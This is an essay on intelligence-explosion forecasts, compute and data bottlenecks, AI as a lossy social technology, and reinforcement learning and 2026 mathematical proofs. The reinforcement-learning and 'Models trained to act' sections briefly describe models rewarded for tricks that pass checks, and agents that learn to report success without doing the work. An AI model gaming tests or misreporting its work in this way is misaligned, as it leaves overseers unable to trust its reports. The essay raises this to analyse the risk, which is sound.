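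The model may also understate what AI could do. If AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's method would count this only as more efficient work on one task. Other forecasters expect superhuman research taste to be a major cause of an explosion.

The model's most serious omission is the compute that companies use for training and experiments. It includes chips only as a way of running AI researchers. Tadepalli describes experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He presents the model as an account of what AI labour could contribute and leaves the rest of the compute problem for later work.

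### Chips for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, it could not run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. The extra researchers might still help by choosing experiments more carefully and designing them to use less compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute in this way. Their σ differs from Tadepalli's, which measures how easily one research task can make up for another. They collected figures on staff, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

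The method relies on the fact that a company trying to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input has become relatively cheaper. The size of the shift shows how easily one input can replace the other. Over those years the price of computing fell a long way relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more compute per employee. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.58% in research compute per employee, which makes σ 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Labour and compute therefore look like good substitutes.

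Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. Frontier models were growing quickly, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger, so they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its latest model. This measure gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case of the vans and drivers.

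The two results are opposite because they rely on prices that moved in opposite directions. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on staff. A unit of raw computing was getting cheaper, so the growing share spent on it suggests that companies were using it as a substitute for staff. A near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive because each one needed so much more computing. Companies spent a larger share on experiments even as the price rose, so they apparently could not manage with fewer.

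In Whitfill and Wu's version of the growth equation, this difference decides whether a lasting software explosion is plausible. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for the fixed supply of compute, and an explosion again requires r to be above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But then a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

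A ceiling could still allow a temporary burst of progress. Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, according to figures from Ho and Whitfill that Tadepalli cites. With that share, Whitfill and Wu's equation implies that unlimited AI labour could multiply research effort by at most 1.5 if σ were 0.5, slightly less than 2 if it were 0.61, about 5 if it were 0.8 and about 38 if it were 0.9. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore limit progress much more than a small remaining share of human-only tasks.

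Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so it is a poor basis for learning how companies changed that number in response to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but accounting for the size of frontier models changed it completely when it should have changed it little.

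Their data also cover a period when AI contributed almost nothing to research. Companies would have had little reason to find ways to get more out of each experiment if compute was getting cheaper every year, but they would have a very strong reason with millions of AI researchers competing for the same chips.

The most obvious workaround is to extrapolate better from small experiments. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a tenth the size, the same chips could run ten times as many. Researchers already use "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's size, its training and its performance, to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation in their model but assume that people and AI are equally good at it. Chan and colleagues also mention methods that need less compute and algorithmic advances that need no experiments.

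More efficient software would not solve the problem by itself. Each experiment would need less compute, but the company would use the same advance to train a more powerful frontier model, and the experiments might have to grow to match. If useful experiments can stay small while the best models improve, compute may not be much of an obstacle. Ho and Whitfill discuss the disagreement over whether they can in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Companies could test this by, for example, giving similar research teams very different amounts of compute and comparing their progress.

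### Training runs and work that has to happen in order

Chan and colleagues say a frontier training run can take three months or more, which gives a practical figure for the generation time Ord discusses. A company that needed a new three-month run for every round of improvement could complete at most four rounds a year, however many AI researchers it had.

This is a problem for Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months. Their first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, the third about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Five full training runs, one after another, would fit into the 17 months. Most of the nine doublings would therefore have to reach the AI researchers by some means other than a newly trained frontier model.

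A company could keep improving the same model after pre-training, for example with more reinforcement learning or better tools, or it could shorten its training runs. If training became three times as efficient, the company could produce an equally capable model in one month instead of three. It could also divide the gain between speed and capability, but it could not use all of it for both. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either post-training improvements or shorter runs can go.

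Eth and Davidson also treat training time as a major obstacle to a software explosion, alongside the limit that fixed compute places on experiments. Both obstacles are more likely to prevent sudden progress than to prevent progress altogether. Four large improvements a year would still be very fast by ordinary standards, and each model could differ more from the last than it does now.

Research also takes time because some steps depend on others. A thousand people can read a thousand papers at once, but they can't analyse an experiment until it has finished. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the standard growth models ignore this limit. In those models, going from 10 million researchers to 20 million speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Trammell thinks this is implausible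 because extra researchers help only if a company can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results.

This objection applies even if λ, the parameter for duplicated effort, is well below 1, because a low λ makes each doubling of the workforce less useful but never makes additional researchers useless. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked these equations only against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion. Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but expects the limit on parallel work to matter for the evidence and the timing.

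AI researchers could partly escape this limit by thinking faster than people, so that a chain of 50 steps took hours instead of months. But they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, so the remaining delay would depend on the chips as much as on the researchers.

### The supply of human text

Pre-training uses enormous amounts of human-written text, and people write new text at a fairly steady pace. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is better at the work than they are.

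A shortage of text would matter less if models learned more from each page. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and colleagues suggesting that most algorithmic progress has this effect, so that better algorithms partly substitute for more data. They also cite researchers who still expect high-quality data to run short.

The main workaround is to let models generate their own data. In mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts when a program can check the results. This has made recent progress less dependent on new human text, though that doesn't settle whether it can take AI beyond what people already know.

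AI research is unusually well suited to this method. An agent can change training code, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster. In biology, an agent may have to wait for cells to grow, and the result may be noisy or expensive. The data limit might therefore let the loop continue in AI research but hold back many other fields where people hope to use AI.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without much immediate effect elsewhere. Easily checked feedback makes the loop easier to start, but a loop that was too narrow could stall. AI might become excellent at optimising what a computer can measure, such as the speed of a piece of code, but remain poor at finding the new ideas that later progress depends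 on.

### Chips, electricity and the loop through hardware

The definition of a software explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, but the actual stock is growing very fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled each year. If this growth continued, companies could run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time, which would ease several limits on a software explosion.

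Compute may not keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints. Chip factories take years to build, and the largest training runs may soon need gigawatts of electricity. A slowdown in hardware would probably slow progress in software too, since past algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute.

More efficient software gets more work from the same chips and electricity, but AI could also help to increase the supply of both. AI tools already help engineers to design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that robots might eventually automate chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds these possibilities into a model of the whole economy. In this model, better software and better chips each increase the AI labour available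 for research on the other, and higher output from the rest of the economy pays for more chips.

Each connection can be weak as long as the combined effect overcomes diminishing returns. Growth becomes explosive in the model if every dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. To check this condition, Davidson and colleagues need to know the share of income that goes to labour, how quickly research gets harder in each sector and how many tasks AI has taken over.

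In their model, surprisingly little automation would lead to explosive growth. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, 13% would be enough, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating hardware research has a far larger effect than automating the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware than elsewhere. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, a singularity occurs within six years.

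These results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson and colleagues set σ to 1 for the 13% threshold, so a shortage of human labour slows growth but puts no ceiling on output. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling formula implies that a process in which AI could do 13% of the tasks could increase its output by at most 43%, even with unlimited AI labour. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over 13% of jobs and then stopped.

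Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI, but acknowledge that their six-year simulation leaves them out. They also show that explosive growth remains possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for software research alone, which makes the theoretical result more convincing. But neither model can predict which tasks AI will take over or when, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence that would settle the question.

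Growth that is explosive in the mathematical sense might still not be sudden. Davidson and colleagues note that if the feedback were only just strong enough to produce such growth, output could take many decades to start growing very fast. The hardware loop would also have to wait for people or robots to build factories, power stations and data centres. It could keep a chip shortage from being permanent, but it is unlikely to compress years of AI progress into a few months unless software improvements already account for most of the speed-up.

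## How AI works as a filter of information

The prediction that AI will plateau as a widely used information filter is based on a shortage of human attention, whereas the scarce inputs in an intelligence explosion are chips, data and time. People can read and listen for only so many hours a day, and on this view AI matters mainly because it reduces the amount they have to take in.

### Information uses up attention

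In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) compared information to rabbits, which eat up the lettuce as they multiply. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information falls on these recipients. When Simon suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it, the answer usually alarmed them.

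Simon's rule for designing organisations was that a new computer or department saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". It can do this by storing material that others would otherwise have to receive, or by turning it into something that takes less time to read. He thought designers should begin with how much information a system will keep away from everyone else, rather than with the information it will supply, as they usually do.

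Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, cites Simon's example of a Foreign Office that broke the rule. Its teleprinters fell behind during eventful periods, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the Foreign Minister and his staff could read the extra messages.

A language model passes Simon's test when people use it to reduce 300 pages to one, but not when they use it to expand one line into 300 pages that somebody else has to read. Anthropic's engineers have much the same problem as the Foreign Office, because they now produce code with AI faster than their colleagues can review it.

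A filter can also hold back too much. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, replying to Simon at the 1971 session, argued that attention depends on memory, because people have to recognise what they see and learn from how they responded last time. Caulfield reports that Deutsch wanted organisations to keep several routes for information, so that a single bottleneck could not remove something important. This is a good argument against having every department rely on summaries from the same AI model.

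### What a coarse-graining throws away

Every filter of this kind relies on coarse-graining, a term from physics. *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* explains that it means averaging out detail to leave the bulk behaviour. For example, an engineer can describe the air in a tyre by its pressure and temperature without knowing where any molecule is.

Information theory can measure this loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose wheat comes in four equally likely grades. Finding the grade of a load takes two questions, one to find out whether it is in the top two grades and another to choose between the two grades that remain. The grade therefore carries two bits. If a merchant merges the top two grades into "good" and the bottom two into "poor", the label gives the answer to only the first question. It carries one bit,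 and nobody can recover the other from the label.

The amount of information lost depends on where the merchant divides the grades. A label that separates the top grade from the other three carries only about 0.81 bits. But bits measure the amount of information, not its usefulness. A miller who cares only whether wheat is good enough for bread loses nothing he needs if the label separates the wheat that is from the wheat that isn't.

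Rare facts show the difference most clearly. Suppose one load in a thousand contains something poisonous. Leaving that fact off the label loses an average of about 0.011 bits per load, roughly a ninetieth of what the merchant lost by merging the grades. A designer who wanted to keep as many bits as possible would therefore drop the poison warning before the grade.

In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi use an example from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. A national grain market needed standard grades so that people could buy wheat without inspecting it. The grades made trade easier for everyone but helped the owners of the grain elevators more than the farmers, because the owners could mix loads.

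To take an invented example, suppose wheat that scores 60 or more out of 100 sells for $1.00 a bushel and anything worse sells for 80 cents. An elevator owner buys one bushel that scores 80 and two that score 50, for $2.60. The owner mixes them to get an average score of 60 and sells all three for $3.00. The farmer with the best wheat gets nothing extra for beating the cutoff by 20 points, and the others get nothing extra for missing it by only 10. The grade doesn't record where each load stood within it, but the owner can still inspect the wheat and profits from knowing. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were robbing them but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

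### From a million films to ten, and from a library to a paragraph

A recommender system, such as the software that chooses films for a streaming service's home page, compresses its records about people and then selects what to show them. A service with a million users and 100,000 films has 100 billion possible user-film pairs, but records of what happened for only a tiny fraction of them. To estimate the rest, the system gives each user and each film a list of numbers, called an embedding. With 100 numbers in each list, it stores 110 million numbers, about one for every 900 pairs.

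The system predicts a user's interest in a film by multiplying each number in the user's list by the matching number in the film's list and adding the results. With two numbers per list, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.74, while the same user and a film at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18. The system then ranks the films by score and displays perhaps ten. If the user skips the film that scored 0.74, an algorithm changes both lists slightly so that the next prediction is lower. The system doesn't record why anyone watched a film, so it may recommend cartoons for weeks to an adult who played them for a visiting nephew.

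A language model compresses text rather than people's viewing habits. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) describes it as a probability model of sequences of symbols, which pre-training fits to the training text. A prompt narrows the model's predictions from what people write in general to what they write after that prompt.

Almost any long prompt is new to the model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 words. The model therefore can't rely on finding the same prompt in its training text and has to treat different prompts as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. When asked for a letter to a bakery in Leeds, it draws on letters to cafés, shops and other bakeries, and largely ignores the differences between them. Smoothing lets the model give sensible answers to new prompts, but ignoring those differences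 is also one of the ways it loses detail.

Finally, the software picks a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Unlike a recommender, which returns things that somebody made, a language model returns a passage that may not appear anywhere in its training text, usually with no sign of which writers it drew on. Farrell and Shalizi note that researchers with access to both the model and the training text can trace some of these connections, but an ordinary user can't.

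### More like a market than a mind

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this description. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, change how people pass on what they know. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, coordinate large numbers of people by summarising what they know and want. Large models do some of both. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

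| System | Takes in | Passes on | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | Conditions of supply and demand | One number | Harm to outsiders, such as carbon emissions |
| Grain grade | The qualities of a load | A category | Differences within the grade |
| Official statistics | The activity of a whole country | A few totals | Whatever the categories leave out |
| Recommender system | What users watched and skipped | A short list | The reasons for their choices |
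| Language model | A vast collection of text | A new passage | Rare cases, and who wrote what |

William Cullerne Bown objects that a price is a single number and an election picks one winner, whereas a language model can produce almost anything. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, replies that bureaucracies also create classification systems that people can use for many purposes. That is a fair answer, but it makes "social technology" a very broad category, which Farrell thinks might include spreadsheets too.

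Simon's career supports the idea that an organisation and a computer can do the same job. By January 1956, he and Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic but did not yet have a computer to run it on. As Shalizi recounts, Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students one evening and gave each a card with instructions for one part of the program. They followed the cards and proved the theorems.

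Shalizi therefore thinks it makes little sense to fear that language models will become uncontrollable intelligences. He compares this fear to having nightmares about library card catalogues "going feral". In his view, a model offers stored intellect, meaning the formulas and conventions that people have built up over centuries, but lacks the live intelligence that created them.

The claim that the singularity has already happened comes from a short 2010 essay by Shalizi, which Farrell quotes at length. Shalizi finds all the features that people expect of a singularity in the Industrial Revolution, including unpredictable technological growth and a disorienting change in how people lived. He counts markets and bureaucracies, which calculate constantly and without regard for anyone, as its inhuman intelligences. Shalizi wrote that this singularity was over by 1918. Farrell drops the end date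 and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, with AI as its latest stage.

The history of the nineteenth century shows that machines can transform a society without having minds, but it is weaker evidence against a future intelligence explosion. Steam engines helped people build better steam engines, but people still designed them. Good's prediction depends on machines taking over the design work, and this history cannot show whether they will.

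### Rare cases, unequal gains and gamed reports

The theory is most useful for predicting how AI will fail. Models that learn by reducing their average error do best on common cases and worst on rare ones, for much the same reason that the grain merchant drops the warning about poison. In an example Farrell and Shalizi take from the political scientist Daniel Berliner, AI can sort thousands of public comments on proposed regulations into themes, but it is poor at spotting the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of. Finding such comments is much of the reason for asking the public.

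They also cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein's comparison of officials and algorithms that deal directly with the public. An official who meets a strange case can use it to work out what a policy should mean, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. Current models can do better than this suggests if they are asked to look for unusual cases, and a better model can make finer distinctions. Some loss will always remain, but the argument doesn't establish how much.

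The gains can also be large. A big organisation may have paperwork in a Nebraska field office that would be valuable when combined with statistics collected in Florida and national data held near Washington. Farrell and Shalizi think language models could do a great deal to connect such records. Models could also translate between the jargons of the US armed services, whose differences in terminology cause enough trouble that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them. But some of those differences reflect differences in how the services operate, and a smooth translation could hide these until an operation was under way.

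Any new summary will help some people more than others, as the grain grades did. AI may make this unfairness harder to fight, because the distinctions a neural network makes internally may match no human concept, whereas Chicago's farmers could at least read the definition of a grade. People might know that a system was treating them badly without being able to say what it had left out. But officials would have the same difficulty in steering it. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

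People also change their behaviour once they know that a filter affects them. China's leaders have trouble finding out what lower officials are doing, so they have used statistics such as provincial GDP to decide whom to reward. Provincial officials found ways to improve the figures, and the leaders looked for figures that were harder to manipulate. If the leaders now asked a language model to assess each province from its internal documents, officials could manipulate that assessment too. They direct the people who write the documents and could have them include whatever the model tends to treat as a sign of success.

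Such distortions have had terrible results. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Because the reports were false, a better summary of them would not have helped. The leaders needed another source, which was Deutsch's point about redundancy.

The speed of the feedback varies with the technology. A company can update a recommender cheaply and often, so the system and its users can keep adjusting to each other. Developers update frontier language models much less often, which may give people longer to learn a model's weaknesses, although a developer can change the model's hidden instructions quickly.

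### Does a social technology have to level off?

Even if AI is a social technology that produces lossy summaries, it could keep improving. Markets, bureaucracies and print all became far more powerful over the past two centuries, and summaries can be made more complete. An argument for a plateau also needs a claim about what limits the models.

Farrell and colleagues say that more data and computing power will not turn large models into intelligent agents, because the models only sample from patterns in human culture, whereas people and animals act on the world, discover that they were wrong and revise their ideas. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, traces this argument to the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues, who expect models to pass on knowledge much better than they discover it. But the prediction applies only to this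 method, not to AI as a whole. Farrell sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day act on the world and revise its ideas in this way, since human brains do.

One can accept the theory without the prediction. Underwood (2025), in *A more interesting upside of AI*, agrees that AI is a cultural technology but does not know whether current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, and does not much care. Underwood doubts that "super-intelligence" is the right way to think about AI's effects because important decisions need independent people who can argue with one another and cannot edit or delete one another, and a more intelligent system would not change that.

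Farrell and Shalizi make a similar argument about government. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the wider economy. A computer can find the best way to reach a goal once someone has defined it, but no calculation can establish how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Officials at every level make such choices and often revise the goals as they go. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI cannot replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise, and that the same is true of any plausible artificial general intelligence descended from current technology.

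Some people in government have believed otherwise. Farrell (2026) argues in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that expectations of imminent superhuman AI contributed to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration. One person close to the project told Farrell or Shalizi that losing expert staff would not harm national security, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway.

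The argument about competing goals is convincing for politics but much weaker for AI research, where agents can measure many improvements automatically. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin in one of the areas where institutions and conflicting values matter least. Its effects would still have to reach everyone else through governments, firms and courts, which may adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption is a reason to doubt that society would change overnight, but it gives little reason to think that AI capability will stop rising.

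### Models trained to act

The description of a model as a summary of text fits pre-training well but fits reinforcement learning much less well, because reinforcement learning rewards answers for their quality, not for their resemblance to the training text.

Suppose only 1% of the attempted solutions to some kind of programming problem in the training text are correct. A perfectly faithful model of that text would get about 1% of such problems right. If developers test the model's answers and reward the ones that pass, the rate might rise to 90%. The model would then be much better at programming, but its output would match what people write less closely.

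The extra information comes from the tests. Each pass or fail supplies at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average when 1% of answers pass, so learning this way is slow at first. The pre-trained model must also succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Training therefore still starts from human text, though that text no longer determines the result.

pbloem (2026), in a short social media post, draws the conclusion that models trained in this way behave much more like agents than like next-word predictors, and are "not simple compressions of the training data". A post carries little authority, but the argument follows directly from how developers train the models. It is the most serious problem for the theory, and it has become more serious since early 2025, because agents now carry out much longer tasks. A card catalogue cannot carry out any.

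Farrell, Shalizi and their colleagues have partial answers. In a footnote, Shalizi accepts that training on human feedback deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of its training text, and he thinks the possibilities are "huge". The 2025 article treats such feedback as one more human contribution, since it comes from tens of thousands of people who rate the model's answers. This argument works for ratings, but much less well when a program marks the answers, because the people who wrote the program may not know which answers it will accept.

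Farrell also discusses an account by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in which a model plays characters drawn from its training text, and much of its later training keeps it in one role, such as a helpful assistant. This explains how a store of culture can produce something that acts like an agent. Shalizi is stricter, and says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of one. But if that text includes commands to change files and a computer carries them out, the files change whether or not the model has any desires.

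Another answer is to question what "agent" means. Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, dispute the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual. An AI agent needs somebody to give it a goal, access to other people's software and an organisation that acts on its results, so a social theory can still explain much about it. This defends the claim that AI works through institutions, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do.

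Simon's rule applies to these agents too. A manager who sets an agent to work for eight hours does not want to read every command it ran, and gets a one-page report instead. The report saves attention but leaves the manager in the same position as China's central officials. If training rewarded the agent for passing tests or reporting success, it may have learned to do those things without doing the work, and a one-page report is unlikely to reveal that.

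## Whether a filter of human knowledge can find something new

Some people who see AI as a social technology expect it to be much better at passing on knowledge than at discovering it. If they are right, an intelligence explosion would soon stop, because machines that could only rearrange what people already know would no longer find better ways to build machines. Information theory gives an exact version of this argument.

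### The argument for a ceiling

The argument uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If H(W) is the uncertainty about some fact W, and H(W|D) is the uncertainty that remains after reading a document D, then the document's information about the fact is:

I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W|D)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten writes down the result. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and reading the note leaves about 0.47 bits, so the note carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A reader can translate the note, summarise it or train a neural network on it, but the output can't carry more information about the toss than the note did.

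Now let W be the state of the world, D all human records and M a model that developers built from those records alone. The data-processing inequality is:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

This is a theorem, and it holds however large or capable the model is. Its one condition is that M depends on W only through D. It still holds if training or writing involves random choices. Those choices can produce a new sentence, which may even be true, but nobody can tell it from the false ones without further evidence.

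The ceiling is higher than it sounds because D stands for all the records together. A second witness who is equally unreliable but makes mistakes independently would raise the total information about the coin to about 0.74 bits. A model trained on many people's writing can therefore hold more information than any one of them had.

People have made discoveries by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and apparently nobody had connected their findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

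### Where the argument stops

The inequality measures information but not the work needed to use it. If someone multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product, that product determines both primes, so in the mathematical sense it contains all the information about them. Finding them can still take an enormous amount of computing. Similarly, a mathematical proof adds no information to the axioms it starts from, so the inequality doesn't limit how many new theorems a model could prove.

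The condition also fails once a model receives input from somewhere other than human records. If E is the result of an experiment, the limit becomes:

I(W; D, E) = I(W; D) + I(W; E|D)

The last term is what the experiment reveals beyond the records. An agent that times two versions of a program on a real chip may learn something that no person has written down. A proof checker's verdict is also new information to a model in practice, because the model can't reliably work out for itself whether a proof is valid. In strict terms the verdict adds nothing, since the rules of logic already determine it.

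The ceiling therefore applies only to what a model can learn about the world from a fixed collection of text. It doesn't apply to mathematics or to an agent that runs experiments. How much a model gains from outside tests depends on how it learns from them.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with checked answers comes in several versions. In a common one, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, training works like this:

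1. Developers collect problems that a program can mark, such as calculations, coding tasks and formal proofs.
2. The model makes several different attempts at one problem, say 16.
3. The program gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average. If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25.
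5. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.
6. The updated model makes new attempts, and the process repeats over a very large number of problems.

The model can learn to solve problems without being shown how. If it happens to try a method that no person has used and its answer passes the check, training makes it more likely to use that method again.

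The process has weaknesses. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail in about 85% of groups and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that are hard but that the model can sometimes solve. In the simplest version, every word in an attempt gets the same credit, so training rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It also rewards any trick that gets a wrong answer marked correct.

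### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models usually solved more when given dozens or hundreds.

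Training can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about two with one attempt at each, and about 99 with 256 attempts at each. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the rest. It now solves about 54 with one attempt at each, but can never solve more than 60, however many attempts it makes.

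Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied later that year that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the original models on competition mathematics. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia report training a small model for much longer than usual, on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tasks the range of solvable problems hardly grew.

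These results are compatible, because short training on familiar problems mostly sharpens abilities the model already has, while longer training on unfamiliar problems can add new ones. The difference between sharpening and adding also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 1 in 10^50, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance of finishing rises to about 8%. The model can now prove a theorem that was out of reach, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already take.

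### What was new in the mathematics of 2026

The proofs of 2026 are a harder test than these experiments because nobody had a solution for the models to copy. They show what finished systems can discover, but not which stage of training was responsible.

The first result to impress specialists widely came in May. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a plane. The best arrangement known was based on a square grid, and Erdős conjectured that nobody could do much better. OpenAI describes how its model disproved this using algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems larger than the whole numbers. The mathematician Will Sawin told The Decoder that the new arrangement gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The model found an unexpected use for existing tools, as a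 very good filter of human knowledge might be expected to do. The result was still good enough for a top mathematics journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the error in a standard formula for counting the primes below a number never grows much faster than the number's square root. For a trillion, the square root is a million, and the formula is off by only about 38,000 out of about 37.6 billion primes. Anthropic reports that in August a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Drawing on decades of earlier work, it raised the share of these zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

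On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called a kernel tests every step against the basic rules of logic. Unlike a language model, it makes no statistical guesses. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers.

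The proof derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. He constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 points. The method is hard to adapt to ordinary whole numbers, because counting repeated zeros involves something like differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the usual sense.

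Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how they divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the right setting for them. Claude then went much further. It suggested a chain of √X lifts for the primes up to X, or a million lifts for the primes below a trillion.

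Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas as constructing objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In the simplest example, a whole number divisible by 2^100 must be either zero or at least 2^100 in size, so proving that it is smaller than 2^100 proves that it is zero.

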